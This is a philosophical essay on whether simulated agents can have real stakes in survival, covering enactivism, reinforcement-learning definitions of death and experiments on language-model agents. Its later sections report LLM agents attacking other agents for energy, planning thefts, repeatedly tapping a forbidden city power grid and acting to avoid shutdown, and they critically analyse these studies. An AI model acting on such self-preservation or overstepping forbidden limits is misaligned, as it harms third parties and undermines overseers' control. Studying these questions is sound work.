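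The enactivist Varela (1997), who had helped create the 1974 simulated cell, wrote that simulations "can only be a help, not a reconstitution" of life. Bogotá explains in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?* that enactivists define autopoiesis as autonomy in the molecular domain. A simulated cell contains no molecules, so it is not autopoietic under this definition, but the definition leaves open whether it is autonomous.

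### The agent's hunger and the computer's electricity

The computer's physical activity has very little to do with how hungry the agent is. A computer stores the number 8 as 1000 and the number 7 as 0111. If each 1 is a charged memory cell, then when the agent takes a step and drops from 8 units of energy to 7, the number of charged cells rises from one to three, so the memory holds more charge after the agent has spent energy. These charges are minute in any case, and the processor draws much the same current whether the counter is at 10 or 0, because it carries out much the same instructions. If a hungry agent plans its route more carefully, the processor may even do slightly more work.

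The agent needs both simulated energy and electricity, and it can have one without the other. An agent with 10 units of simulated energy stops if someone unplugs the computer, and more electricity doesn't help an agent that has run out of units.

*Questioning Computationalism* illustrates the same separation with a thought experiment. You are lying in bed, adjusting the blankets to keep a comfortable temperature. Without your knowledge, an alien superintelligence scans you and your surroundings and continues your life as a perfect simulation. If the alien computer overheats, it will stop, and the simulated you will stop with it. Throwing off a simulated blanket changes only the simulated temperature, which poses no danger to the computer, so the simulated you cannot keep the computer from overheating.

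Thagard, in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, argues that real information processing depends on energy and that energy depends on particular materials. This is a reason to doubt that a mind could run on any material. But a computer's use of electricity is metabolism only in Boden's weakest sense, and it doesn't turn the number in the grid into a need for electricity.

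An agent's need for virtual energy could be real even though it is separate from the computer's need for electricity. Bacteria in a heated laboratory incubator need sugar, and the incubator needs electricity. The bacteria need the sugar even though they can do nothing about a power cut and eating does not reduce the electricity the incubator uses.

What sets the bacteria apart is that sugar powers what they do, whereas the wall socket powers every step the grid agent takes, including the steps towards food. Jonas's engine at least burned its petrol. (Builders of robots that run on what they forage avoid this problem by making the two needs one.)

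This objection applies to the simulated cell as much as to the energy counter, because the processor runs just as well when the cell's membrane is in pieces. Anyone who relies on the objection has to treat the two alike, even though they end differently. A defender of simulated patterns can reply that the electricity is part of the physics of the cell's world. That reply works only if a thing can maintain itself without obtaining the energy for its own activity, which Boden and the strict enactivists deny.

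### What exactly would be at risk

If hunger threatens something in the computer, it should be possible to say what that thing is. Olson put this question to supporters of computer-generated life and found that they had given no clear answer.

The program is the least promising candidate for being alive. Olson points out that a program, as distinct from any particular copy of it, is a piece of information, and information by itself doesn't change, whereas living things grow, metabolise and die. Calling the program alive would be like calling the species *Elephas maximus* alive, as opposed to the individual elephants.

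Olson thinks the hardware is a better candidate for life. He suggests that electronic activity might unite some of the metal and silicon inside a computer into a living thing, as chemical activity unites the atoms of a bacterium. The creature would be a spidery object that could not move about, and when the program stopped it would die and leave "a wiry corpse". Olson calls this idea bold but not obviously absurd, and he thinks it is the most defensible way to understand computer-generated life. However, it does not support the view that simulated hunger is real. Such a creature would live on electricity, so food in the grid would not feed it, and the energy counter would not measure its health.

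Someone might say instead that the living thing is the process, the run itself, which does end when the counter reaches zero. Olson objects that an elephant's metabolism is also a process, so if processes can be alive, then wherever we thought there was one living elephant there are two, the animal and its metabolism. This may not trouble a follower of Jonas much, who already holds that an organism is nothing over and above its activity. A harder problem in the grid simulation is to say which part of the run is the agent, since the same processor moves the agent, grows the food and subtracts the energy.

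The remaining candidate is the pattern of data. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, structures of data in a computer that have real effects. On this view, which he calls virtual realism, the grid agent has a definite location and real causal powers. For example, the number 3 in its counter makes it turn towards food.

But Chalmers holds that only some virtual things are genuine examples of what they depict. A virtual calculator can be a real calculator, but a virtual car is not a real car because it cannot physically transport anyone. The agent can therefore be a real object, and its counter a real number, without its hunger being real hunger. Virtual realism answers the objection that the simulation contains nothing real, but it leaves open whether the agent has anything to lose.

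Each of the five views has to choose what, if anything, in a simulation could have something at stake. Those who think that regulating a variable is enough must choose the run, because neither the program nor the computer is any worse off when the variable reaches zero. Those who choose a habit must say whether it includes the simulated surroundings as well as the controller. Defenders of precarious patterns must choose the data and explain which changes the pattern can survive. Those who require a loss outside the simulation choose the hardware, and must explain why what happens to it should matter to a program that could move to another machine. Strict enactivists reject all four candidates, but must explain why self-production has to involve molecules without simply defining it that way.

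### Getting wet inside the simulation

A common reply to Searle is that a simulated storm does make people wet, namely the simulated people standing in it. The idea behind this reply, which the physicist Steen Rasmussen expressed in 1992 in a passage Olson quotes, is that an artificial organism must perceive a reality that is as real for it as ours is for us. On this reply, we should not expect the storm to wet anything outside the simulation, and a simulated death is real for the agent that dies.

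We can accept part of the reply. A simulated storm can make a simulated house wet, in the sense that the program changes the house's state from dry to wet and then treats the house as wet. In the same sense, the grid agent starves in the grid. But characters also die in novels, and nobody loses anything by it. Olson asks why we should say that programmers create worlds if we don't say that Tolkien created one when he wrote *The Hobbit*. Programs are far more detailed than novels, but detail does not make a description true of anything.

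Causation distinguishes a simulation from a description better than detail does. One state of a running program causes the next, whereas page 40 of a novel does not cause page 41. This difference explains why a simulation can surprise its programmer. But the causes are events in an ordinary computer. They support Chalmers's claim that the agent is a digital object in our world, and they give no reason to believe in a second world where it is really hungry.

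The rest of the reply depends on the words "for it". A house can be wet without experiencing wetness. A death can be real *for* an agent only if the agent has a point of view, and Rasmussen assumes from the start that the organism perceives. That assumption may be reasonable in some cases. If a computer simulated a human brain in full detail, and if functionalists are right about minds, the simulated person would feel the simulated rain and could dread dying. Functionalism would then be the reason to count that person as a subject. The grid agent has a position, a counter and a rule for finding food, and no widely held theory of mind counts it as a subject on those grounds.

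Enactivists have a further reason to resist. They hold that an organism has a point of view because it maintains itself, so they would be arguing in a circle if they assumed that the agent has a point of view and used that to show that its simulated self-maintenance is genuine.

Constitutive stakes don't require feeling, so a simulated cell could have them even if it feels nothing. Whether it does depends on one premise, that a system can maintain itself without obtaining the energy and material its activity physically uses. Langton would accept this premise and Boden would reject it, even if they agreed about every current and voltage in the computer. The premise makes no difference to the energy counter, which neither builds nor repairs anything. Anyone who thinks the counter gives an agent something at stake has to argue that stakes don't require a metabolism.

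## Whether the end of a run is a death

The grid agent has no metabolism, but it seems to die, because its run ends at zero and it makes no more moves. If that ending is a real death, the agent may have its own continuation to lose. But when reinforcement learning researchers say that an agent has died, they usually mean an event that the learning program survives unharmed and often improved.

### What survives when an agent dies

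Reinforcement learning commonly divides an agent's experience into episodes. An episode ends in a terminal state, after which the agent can change nothing. The program then resets the environment to a starting position. The terminal state may be a simulated death or a success, such as a robot reaching the exit of a maze, and the same line of code can handle both. The agent's policy, the rule that selects its actions based on what it observes, carries over to the next episode. In many current systems the policy is a neural network, and a learning algorithm adjusts its connections according to how each episode went.

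*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) reports how agents died while learning to play NetHack, a game of exploring dungeons. As training went on, starvation and traps killed a smaller share of the agents, most likely because agents that had learned to go deeper and fight monsters died in combat first. In two of the tasks, agents soon learned to avoid eating rotten corpses, although food poisoning became a prominent cause of death again towards the end of training. The policy improved through repeated deaths, whereas an animal cannot learn from being fatally poisoned.

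In a multiplayer game, an agent can continue in the same episode after it dies. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), the program replaces a dead player's actions with a command that does nothing, hides the player from the others and continues the episode until every player has died. Until then, the dead player's observations include the fact that it is dead.

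When an episode ends, the body in it is gone, along with its position and health, and a reset supplies another body without bringing that one back. The policy continues into the next episode, having learned a little from the last. Someone who says that nobody died is thinking of the policy, while someone who says that the agent died is thinking of the body, or perhaps of the policy's one run in that body, which is over.

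The answer also depends on what the program discards. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) studies agents that learn partly from their predecessors, and it counts either an episode or a whole training run as a "generation". When an episode ends, the agent may lose what it learned and held in working memory, but its network stays the same. When a training run ends and a new network takes over, the old policy itself can be lost. An ordinary reset leaves the policy intact, so the permissive view has to locate an agent's stakes in the run.

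### Two formal definitions of death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is simple enough to prove things about.

Suppose that after a certain move the grid agent will see food with probability 0.6 and an empty cell with probability 0.3. These add up to 0.9, and under Martin and colleagues' preferred definition, the missing 0.1 is the probability of death. With that probability, the environment sends no observation. The agent acts only in response to observations, so it never acts again.

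The alternative is an absorbing death state, which the agent can never leave. The environment always sends something, so the probabilities add up to 1, but with probability 0.1 the agent enters the death state. From then on it receives the same observation and reward at every step, whatever it does.

Martin and colleagues proved that the two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward, provided the death state pays a reward of 0. To calculate the value of a move, the agent multiplies each possible reward by its probability and adds up the results. An outcome with a reward of 0 adds nothing to the sum, so including it has the same effect as leaving it out. Each move therefore has the same value under both definitions, and the agent behaves identically.

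For an enactivist, though, the two definitions describe very different fates. In one the agent no longer exists, and in the other it stays forever in an unchanging state. Reward can rank these fates against other outcomes, but it cannot mark one of them as the end of the agent. Keramati and Gutkin's reward has this limitation too, since it makes starving to death equivalent to being stuck at the point of starvation.

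### How subtracting 1 makes death attractive

Because death has a value of 0, subtracting the same amount from every reward for living can make an agent prefer death. Suppose an agent can end its run now or live for three more steps, each with a reward of +0.5, without discounting. Living is worth +1.5 and dying 0, so the agent lives. If we subtract 1 from every reward for living, each step brings −0.5 and living is worth −1.5. Dying is still worth 0, so the agent ends its run.

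Subtracting a constant from every reward normally makes no difference to what such an agent does, because all its options get worse by the same amount. It matters here because no reward arrives after death, so there is nothing to subtract 1 from. If the programmer adds an explicit death state and lowers its reward to −1 as well, the rewards for three steps of being dead add up to −3, and those for three steps of living add up to −1.5. The agent then prefers to live, by the same margin of 1.5 as before.

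Martin and colleagues proved the general version for an agent that knows its environment exactly. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids a move that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other move has value. If rewards are always negative, it chooses such a move whenever it can. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that a system would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but they also warn that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

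The example shows that a programmer can reverse an agent's attitude to death without changing how the run ends or the three steps the agent loses. As with a set point of zero, the subtraction changes what the agent pursues. If it also changed what the agent had to lose, a programmer could create or abolish the stakes by changing the scale used to record rewards, which is hard to believe. But the example does not show that the agent has nothing at stake, since an animal whose drives turned against its survival would still die from following them.

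### What an agent can learn about its own death

A learner that stops existing when it dies cannot learn from dying. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its world is safe and that its world kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. The chance of surviving 20 steps in the dangerous world is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so an agent that survives that long should be about 89 per cent confident that its world is safe. A survivor in the dangerous world will be just as confident, because its death is the evidence that would correct it.

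Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI behaves this way in the long run. The more risks it survives, the surer it becomes that its current course will not kill it. It may still believe that something else, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it, provided it never tries.

The NetHack agents learned from dying, which is good evidence that the system doing the learning was not what died. An agent that people switch off and later restart is in a similar position. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, compares it to a person who has been in a coma and can work out from later observations that some time is missing. However often this happens, the agent has only been suspended, so it cannot learn from its history what permanent termination would be. A programmer could teach it to avoid being switched off by giving it a very low reward after each restart, but it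 would only have learned that restarts are unpleasant.

### Agents that nobody resets

An obvious remedy is to stop resetting. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, call an agent mortal if its environment contains terminal states after which it cannot continue within its own world model and no external reset rescues it. They hope agents in these conditions would come to care for themselves and, because they depend on one another, for each other. Antonio Damasio, who with Man had proposed soft, easily damaged robots, is a co-author.

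Their definitions make it possible to say how an agent is doing before it dies:

- Integrity is the extent to which an agent avoids terminal states. The agent has lost it once it is bound to end up in one.
- Health is the likelihood of keeping that integrity over some period.
- Vulnerability is the extent to which changes in the agent's own sensors, policy or means of acting can damage its integrity.

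A grid agent has therefore lost its integrity as soon as it crosses its viability boundary, even if it has a few moves left. Two agents with the same counter value can also differ in health. Suppose a forager and a random wanderer both have 7 units, and over the next 50 steps the forager keeps its integrity in 9 runs out of 10 and the wanderer in 2 out of 10. Over that period, the forager's health is 0.9 and the wanderer's is 0.2.

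The grid agent has little vulnerability, since hunger does not affect its senses or its controller. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention a simulated agent that needs some resource to keep its eyesight sharp. The grid agent could be changed in a similar way, so that with fewer than 4 units it would see only the neighbouring cells and hunger would make food harder to find. This would make it more like an animal, whose hunger weakens the muscles it needs for hunting, though the agent would still not make its own eyes.

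The requirement that nobody resets the agent is harder to interpret. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that terminality is relative to the agent. Outsiders may be able to restore parts of it, but from its own perspective its power to act or recover has fallen to zero. An ordinary grid agent already meets this condition when its run ends, because it can't restart the run itself. By that standard, the grid agent is mortal whether or not anyone resets it. If mortality instead requires that nobody resets the agent, it depends on what a programmer does after the agent has stopped.

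One measure of irreversibility is the time and energy it would take to undo a change. Opening a jar, for example, is much easier to undo than smashing it. By this measure, a grid agent's death is easy to reverse if its program has saved the agent's state.

### Simulated deaths that leave a record

In *Time Without Death*, Liu (2026) holds the stricter view that a death is not constitutive if an outside operator can reset it, roll it back or get around it by copying the agent. Liu points out that programs have included deaths for decades, but the experimenter always decided which agents died and could always turn death off.

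Liu then tested what loss at death does to a population. Simple learning programs tried to match a hidden string of ones and zeros, gradually improving their match. In one condition, a dying agent's skill passed to its successor as an exact copy. In the other, the skill was lost and the successor inherited only an external record of limited size. Individual agents ended up with similar scores, 0.93 with copying and 0.92 with loss. Liu then gave untrained agents only the record from one population or the other. They scored about 0.93 with the record from the population that lost skills at death, and about 0.50, no better than guessing, with the record from the copying population.

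This result depends a good deal on how Liu set up the conditions. The copying agents did not write anything down, so their record was bound to be useless. Liu acknowledges that the experiment built this difference in instead of letting it evolve. In a further version, agents could inherit a tendency to leave records that left them worse off. Loss at death did not reliably make this tendency spread. It helped at one level of difficulty but made no difference at a neighbouring one.

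Another of Liu's experiments bears more directly on stakes. Agents watched others die and leave something to their successors, then had the chance to leave something themselves, which required a sacrifice. Some agents' skills would disappear when they died, while others' would be copied. Both groups learned the pattern about equally well, but the first made the sacrifice about 95 per cent of the time and the second about 5 per cent. Liu concludes that machines can learn by observation how mortal beings behave, but that mortality motivates them only if they cannot escape it themselves. A simpler explanation is that an agent has little reason to make a sacrifice to pass on something that will be passed on anyway.

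By Liu's own test, none of these agents had a constitutive death, because Liu could have stopped the program, restored the dead agents and run it again. If only an inescapable death could motivate an agent, the mortal agents should not have given anything up either. They did, which suggests that behaviour depends on what an agent loses within the run, not on whether someone outside could undo the loss. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) similarly contrasts agents that die irreversibly with agents restored by a reset after every round, and there too the irreversibility is a rule of the experiment.

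### Deleting the backups

The last step a programmer can take toward making an agent mortal is to make its death irreversible. When the counter reaches zero, the program erases the agent's policy and memory, and no backup exists.

It is difficult to see how deleting an agent's other copies could give it stakes that it lacked before. Its energy, its moves and its dependence on food stay the same. If the deletion did give it stakes, the agent would lose them as soon as someone found a forgotten copy on a disk in another building, even though nothing had happened to the agent itself. A loss can also be permanent when nothing is at stake for the thing lost, as when a china vase breaks.

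The same problem arises in medicine. EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, describes a dispute over whether people are dead once their circulation and breathing have stopped permanently. Critics of that definition object that permanent does not mean irreversible, because prompt resuscitation might have revived them. A loss is permanent if nobody will reverse it, but irreversible only if nobody could. Since doctors began to use modern chest compressions around 1960, some cardiac arrests have been reversible that would not have been before, but people's lives still depend just as much on a beating heart.

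On Liu's test, human mortality would no longer be constitutive if medicine could undo every death. Liu concedes that no behavioural experiment can show whether human death is constitutive or merely a fate that nobody happens to be able to spare us. The medical case is a reason to separate two questions that the test combines. One is whether a person's existence depends on their own activity, which is a fact about their body. The other is whether a failure of that activity is final, which depends partly on the available equipment and affects how much the person stands to lose.

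### Copying a mouse

An organism would still have something at stake if it could be copied perfectly, so the stake does not seem to depend on death being irreversible. Bacteria come close to being a test case because they reproduce by dividing. A bacterium in a flask may have millions of nearly identical relatives, and it still starves when it runs out of sugar. A mouse without food would also starve, even if someone had recorded the position of every atom in its body and could replace it with a duplicate on demand.

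Someone who identifies living things with their organisation may object that the duplicate mouse would be the original mouse. Gershenson (2009), in *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?*, describes death as the irreversible end of a process and life as a matter of organisation. Putting an animal through a blender destroys it without removing any of its molecules. Gershenson asks whether an artificial cell has died if we can create another living system with the same organisation. On this view, the end of a grid run would not be a death as long as anyone could restore the run.

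But the owner could build the duplicate while the first mouse was still alive. The two would eat different meals, and one could starve while the other thrived. Building the second mouse after the first had starved would not change what had happened to the first. Someone who thinks that a mouse can survive as its duplicate might say that less was lost, but even on that view the original had to eat to stay alive.

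Having a backup also does not prove that a particular run of a simulated agent had nothing to lose, any more than it would for the mouse. Critics need the stronger argument that the run never kept itself in existence. Whether it did depends on what counts as life, and Gershenson derives different deaths from different definitions of life. If life is computation, death is the end of the computing, and the grid agent may die in that sense. But if life is self-production, death is the loss of the ability to produce oneself, which the grid agent never had.

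### Seeds, tardigrades and frozen agents

*Mortal Machines* (2025) asks what mortality can mean for processes that people can copy, pause, reset or erase. Pausing has a close counterpart in biology. In 2005, Israeli researchers grew a date palm from a seed that was about 2,000 years old. A dried tardigrade, a tiny animal, can walk again after someone adds a drop of water. Neither was dead in the meantime. A grid run paused at 3 units and resumed a year later was not dead either, whereas resetting it to 10 units is more like planting another seed.

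Programs that run out of money can also go dormant. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of design fiction about software agents that live on a blockchain, observes that such an agent can only go bankrupt: it freezes when its wallet is empty and revives when anyone adds money, even decades later. The unfunded OpenLife agent, with its files intact on disk, would be in a similar state.

Strict enactivists often cite this ability to stop and restart as proof that a machine has nothing at stake, as Froese and Ziemke did with the robot whose battery was flat. By itself, this argument would also apply to the tardigrade. The machine's need for someone to revive it doesn't separate the two cases, because the tardigrade also has to wait for water from outside.

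The tardigrade and the agent differ in how dormancy affects them and in what they do when it ends. A dry tardigrade slowly accumulates damage, including breaks in its DNA, and can repair it only once it is wet and its metabolism is running. If it stays dry too long, the damage becomes too great and water no longer revives it. The disk that holds the paused grid run can deteriorate too, but somebody else looks after it. When the run resumes, the agent repairs nothing and takes its next step towards the food, with 3 units left.

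## What survival behaviour in simulated agents shows

A grid agent that heads for food when it has 3 units of energy left behaves as if it wanted to go on living. This behaviour is good evidence of functional stakes, but whether it is evidence of anything more depends on what produces it.

An agent that acts to survive may be pursuing an objective someone gave it, as when homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning rewards an agent for keeping its energy near a set point. It may also be repeating a pattern from human writing. This explanation can apply to language models, which have learned from many stories in which people in mortal danger fight, bargain or run, but not to the simulated animals and robots, which were not trained on text. Or the agent may have a concern of its own, which is what an enactivist would need to find.

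Several research groups have put language models into simulated worlds where the models can starve. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

### Language models in a world of scarce energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used a grid world with 30 cells on each side. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and a cell with food provides 50. At each step the program describes the nearby cells in text, and the model replies with its thoughts and an action. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take what it has. Masumori and Ikegami did not give the models a goal of surviving, but the instructions explained that an agent whose energy drops below zero will "die".

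In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never did. One agent apologised to its victim before attacking. Claude-3.5-Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami then added a sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's earlier aggression may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. It seems at least as plausible that it did not, because the new sentence left the energy rules and the danger unchanged, so an agent concerned about its own continuation had the same reason to attack as before. People also calm down when they learn that a gun is a toy,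 so the drop might still be compatible with a survival instinct. But the world was a simulation in both conditions, so if that explains the drop, the instinct appeared only while the model was mistaken about its situation.

The samples also appear to be small. Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which would fit six trials per condition. In that case, GPT-4o would have attacked in five of the six trials without the sentence and one of the six with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time.

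In another experiment, agents were told to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. On a safe route, seven of the eight models complied every time. When the route crossed poison, and the instructions warned that stepping on it would soon kill the agent, four models complied in only a third of trials. An agent might stop at the poison just because a dead agent can't collect treasure, which doesn't require a survival instinct. Gemini-2.5-Pro killed for energy in half its trials in the earlier experiment but walked into the poison every time in this one, so if it has a survival instinct, a one-line instruction can override it.

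### Starving with food in hand

In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explicitly instructed a robot to survive. Its instructions included the sentence "Avoiding death is always your top priority." The robot lived in an isolated town with its owner and another human character. Language models controlled all three, and each received 15 units of food. Each agent needed three one-unit meals a day, lost a health point at the end of the day for every meal it missed, and died when it had no health points left.

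Fifteen units of food are enough for five days, but the robots died after an average of 1.3 to 3.3 days, depending on the model, with 8 to 12 units uneaten. Each average covers only three runs, but the pattern held for all five models. Chen and colleagues attribute it to weak planning of resources, and a sample plan in their paper shows how this could lead to death. In it, a robot with 12 units of food schedules a day of monitoring food supplies, discussing meals and reviewing strategy, but only one dinner for itself. An agent with 3 health points that eats once a day loses 2 points each night, so it is dead after two days.

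An agent that fails to survive may still be concerned with its survival, just as a bird can die by mistakenly flying into a window. But these robots produced a lot of language about survival without doing the simple thing that survival required. Their rationing may even have come from human writing, since people in stories about food shortages usually eat as little as they can.

Chen and colleagues also tried a more unequal start, in which the robot had no food, its owner had 10 units and the other character had 100. They collected ten first-day plans from each model. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 ethical violations, including 17 thefts. When they added an instruction to behave ethically, the violations disappeared, although the robot still had no food.

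### Power that nobody needed

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes DECIDE-SIM, a simulation that is more informative because some of its conditions contain no real threat. Four copies of the same language model must each last 13 turns, which takes 12.5 units of power. They can draw on a shared battery or tap a city grid that supplies 10 units at a time. The instructions make survival each agent's primary goal but forbid tapping the grid because it powers hospitals and homes.

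In the low-resource condition, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10, so all four can survive if each takes 2.5. In the medium and high conditions, they start with 15 and 30 units each and need nothing more. Mohammadi and Yavari ran 11 models ten times in each condition. For four of the models, the table gives the average number of times per run that the agents tapped the city grid, and the share of agents that survived when resources were low.

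| Model | Taps, low | Taps, medium | Taps, high | Survived, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 34.3 | 24.7 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 34.2 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.3 | 27.6 | 19.7 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 45% |

Even in the low-resource condition, four taps of the city grid would have kept all four agents running. Scarcity made the first three models tap more often, so they had functional stakes to some extent. But most of the tapping continued when the agents had more than twice the power they needed. In one log, an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash calls its 16 units "dangerously low" on the fifth turn, with at most nine turns left to power. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the same instructions but rarely tapped the grid, although more than half of its agents died when resources were low.

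Mohammadi and Yavari then gave two of the models a simulated form of guilt. After an agent tapped the city grid, the program's next description of the situation included a first-person sentence about feeling strong guilt and wanting to put things right. In the low-resource condition, taps fell from 36.0 to 8.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 31.3 to 8.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B. For both models, adding this sentence reduced tapping far more than removing the danger of death did. The added sentence is not evidence that the models felt guilty, and the agents' talk of needing to survive deserves the same caution.

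### An agent that chooses its words to stay alive

The Embodied Mortal Agent picks one of four actions by calculation, without drawing on human stories. Sixin Chen and Taizhou Chen built it for *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, in which they try to make enactivist ideas about language testable. They needed a definition of precariousness that a programmer could check, so they defined a system as precarious if it regulates the conditions of its own continued organisation, integrity or capacity, provided that these conditions can fail, that its actions partly determine how they change, and that the changes affect its later behaviour.

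The two researchers' definition of precariousness is much easier to satisfy than the enactivist one because the system does not have to maintain itself. The forager on the grid meets this definition, and the researchers also count the agents in all three language-model simulations as precarious. Their definition is close to a definition of functional stakes.

The agent starts with 350 points of health, which can only fall. In each encounter, a partner makes a request, phrased either politely or as a transaction. The agent has four options:

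- refuse silently, at no cost
- refuse and appeal for protection, at a cost of 0.25 points
- answer and appeal for protection, at a cost of 1.75
- answer and propose protection as a fair exchange, also at 1.75

If the agent has spoken, the partner decides whether to protect it. Without protection, the surroundings do another 4 points of damage. All damage increases as health falls, eventually nearly doubling. An agent that always stayed silent would last about 60 encounters.

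The agent values an action by the life it can expect to have left afterwards:

V = p × R(health if protected) + (1 − p) × R(health if not protected)

R is the expected number of further encounters the agent would survive if it stayed silent and unprotected from then on. The agent estimates p, the probability of protection, from experience, giving more weight to similarly worded requests and to the same partner. To account for uncertainty, it draws p at random from the range its experience supports, and it takes the action with the highest value. A separate part of the program turns that action into fixed text.

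If the agent is at full health and the damage doesn't vary randomly, it loses 4 points by staying silent. If it answers with an appeal, it loses 1.75 points when its partner protects it and 5.75 when its partner doesn't. When the probability of protection, p, is 0.8, the expected loss from answering is 2.55 points, so answering is better than silence. When p is 0.3, the expected loss rises to 4.55 points, so silence is better.

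The researchers trained one population of agents with partners who tended to protect agents that made an appeal after a polite request and proposed an exchange after a transactional one. They trained another population with partners who had the opposite preferences. After 60 encounters, the two populations had learned opposite ways of speaking.

In the main experiment on precariousness, the researchers continued running each of 200 trained agents in three versions. In the mortal version, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the reset version, the agent suffered the same kind of damage, but the program restored its health before the next encounter. In the third, its health never changed. They repeated the experiment with another 200 agents.

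When the researchers made agents give the kind of answer their partners favoured, the probability of protection rose by about 0.30 in every version. In the reset version, the favoured answer also added about 0.30 encounters to the agent's expected remaining life, but that gain was exactly zero by the next encounter, and only mortal agents kept it. Over the next 40 encounters, mortal agents that used what they had learned about phrasing and partners survived about 1.3 encounters longer than those that ignored it, and about 1.0 longer in the repeat.

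The zero follows from the design, because two agents restored to the same health start the next encounter equal whatever they said in the last one. The result confirms only that the reset cut the link between speech and survival, as the researchers intended. They also found that health influenced the choices of mortal agents slightly more than those of the others, by about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they had given the other two versions a different objective, which awarded 4 points for protection, subtracted a penalty for the action and ignored health. The difference in choices may therefore be due to the objective rather than to mortality.

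The agents whose health never changed give the best reason for caution in interpreting survival behaviour. Nothing could harm them, but they kept adapting their appeals for protection to their partner's phrasing because protection earned points. Someone reading only the conversations would find the same plea from these agents as from agents whose remaining life depended on the answer.

### Telling an objective from a pattern in human text

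The Embodied Mortal Agent's objective is written in its code, but nobody can look up the reasons for a language model's behaviour this way. To test whether the behaviour comes from an objective or from a pattern in human text, experimenters can change the situation so that the two would lead to different actions.

One such change is to rename the energy. The instructions could describe a "blick level" and say that an agent takes no more turns once it reaches zero. The arithmetic would be the same, so an agent working towards an objective should forage as before. An agent that responds to the associations of "energy" and "die" should forage less, or differently. Masumori and Ikegami did a small part of this test in preliminary trials. They replaced "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate" and saw similar behaviour, but they kept the words for energy and death.

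Experimenters could also reverse the reward by telling the model that it scores points for reaching zero quickly. An agent trained by reward alone would learn to starve, just as subtracting 1 from every reward for living can make an agent prefer death. A language model that follows its instructions should also stop eating. If it kept collecting food, habits from human text would be a more likely explanation than the stated objective, which could not account for the behaviour. None of the three language-model studies included this test.

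The remaining change is to remove the terminal state, so that the counter still falls but nothing happens at zero, and to tell the model so. Energy would then not help the model stay active, and continued foraging would need another explanation. DECIDE-SIM came close to this, because in two of its conditions the agents could ignore their power and still reach the end. They kept tapping power anyway, so survival is a poor explanation of most of what they did. Their behaviour fits either a habit of sounding alarmed or a crude objective of getting more power, which the instruction to survive by "maintaining" power may have encouraged. The version of the Embodied Mortal Agent with constant health removed death completely, but it also had a different objective.

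Tests outside closed simulations have a similar problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation, including one in which Lynch and colleagues (2025) had 16 models face an impending shutdown. Some models acted to preserve themselves, but the scenario let them preserve their goals only through harmful action, and they sometimes cited their value to the organisation as a reason. The review concludes that the evidence does not yet show whether the models were preserving themselves as a means to some goal or following simpler patterns triggered by the scenario.

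Both explanations can be true. A language model may have learned from human text how to pursue whatever objective its instructions contain, including survival.

### Whether behaviour could ever decide the matter

Strict enactivists think that no experiment of this kind could reveal a concern of the agent's own, because survival behaviour is neither sufficient nor necessary for having something at stake. They hold that constitutive stakes depend on how a system exists, and systems that exist in different ways can behave alike. A programmer could record every movement of a starving bacterium and replay it as dots on a screen, and nothing would be at stake for the dots. A fish that swims calmly into poisoned water does nothing to save itself, but it still has a life to lose.

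Critics can reply that a requirement with no testable consequence explains nothing. If two agents would respond identically to every threat anyone could devise, insisting that only one is really concerned doesn't help us understand either. Enactivists also seem to lose a reason for attributing concern to bacteria, since their stock example was bacteria swimming towards sugar.

The reply fails against constitutive stakes, because they have testable consequences. An actor playing a starving man may be more convincing than a man who is starving, so a doctor who wants to know which of them needs food will take a blood sample. The equivalent test for an artificial agent is to interfere with whatever is supposed to keep it existing. The Embodied Mortal Agent, like the grid agent, would carry on if a programmer deleted the rule that ends its life at zero. The result of such a test does not depend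 on how well an agent forages or pleads, so the experiments with language models could not have settled the question, however large they were.

The critics have a stronger case against the word "concern". A blood sample can show that a man needs food, but not that the need matters to him. If enactivists hold that needing something to exist is the same as having it matter, tests of how a system persists would be enough to show that something matters to it, but a simulated cell whose membrane falls apart without repair would pass some of those tests. If mattering is something more, enactivists have to explain what difference it makes, and Froese and Taguchi's doubt about whether meaning affects behaviour shows how hard that is.

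Enactivists may also disagree about language models. According to *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Froese, who drew up the two strict requirements with Ziemke, now argues that the most advanced language models are a non-biological form of sense-making and that technology provides their embodiment.
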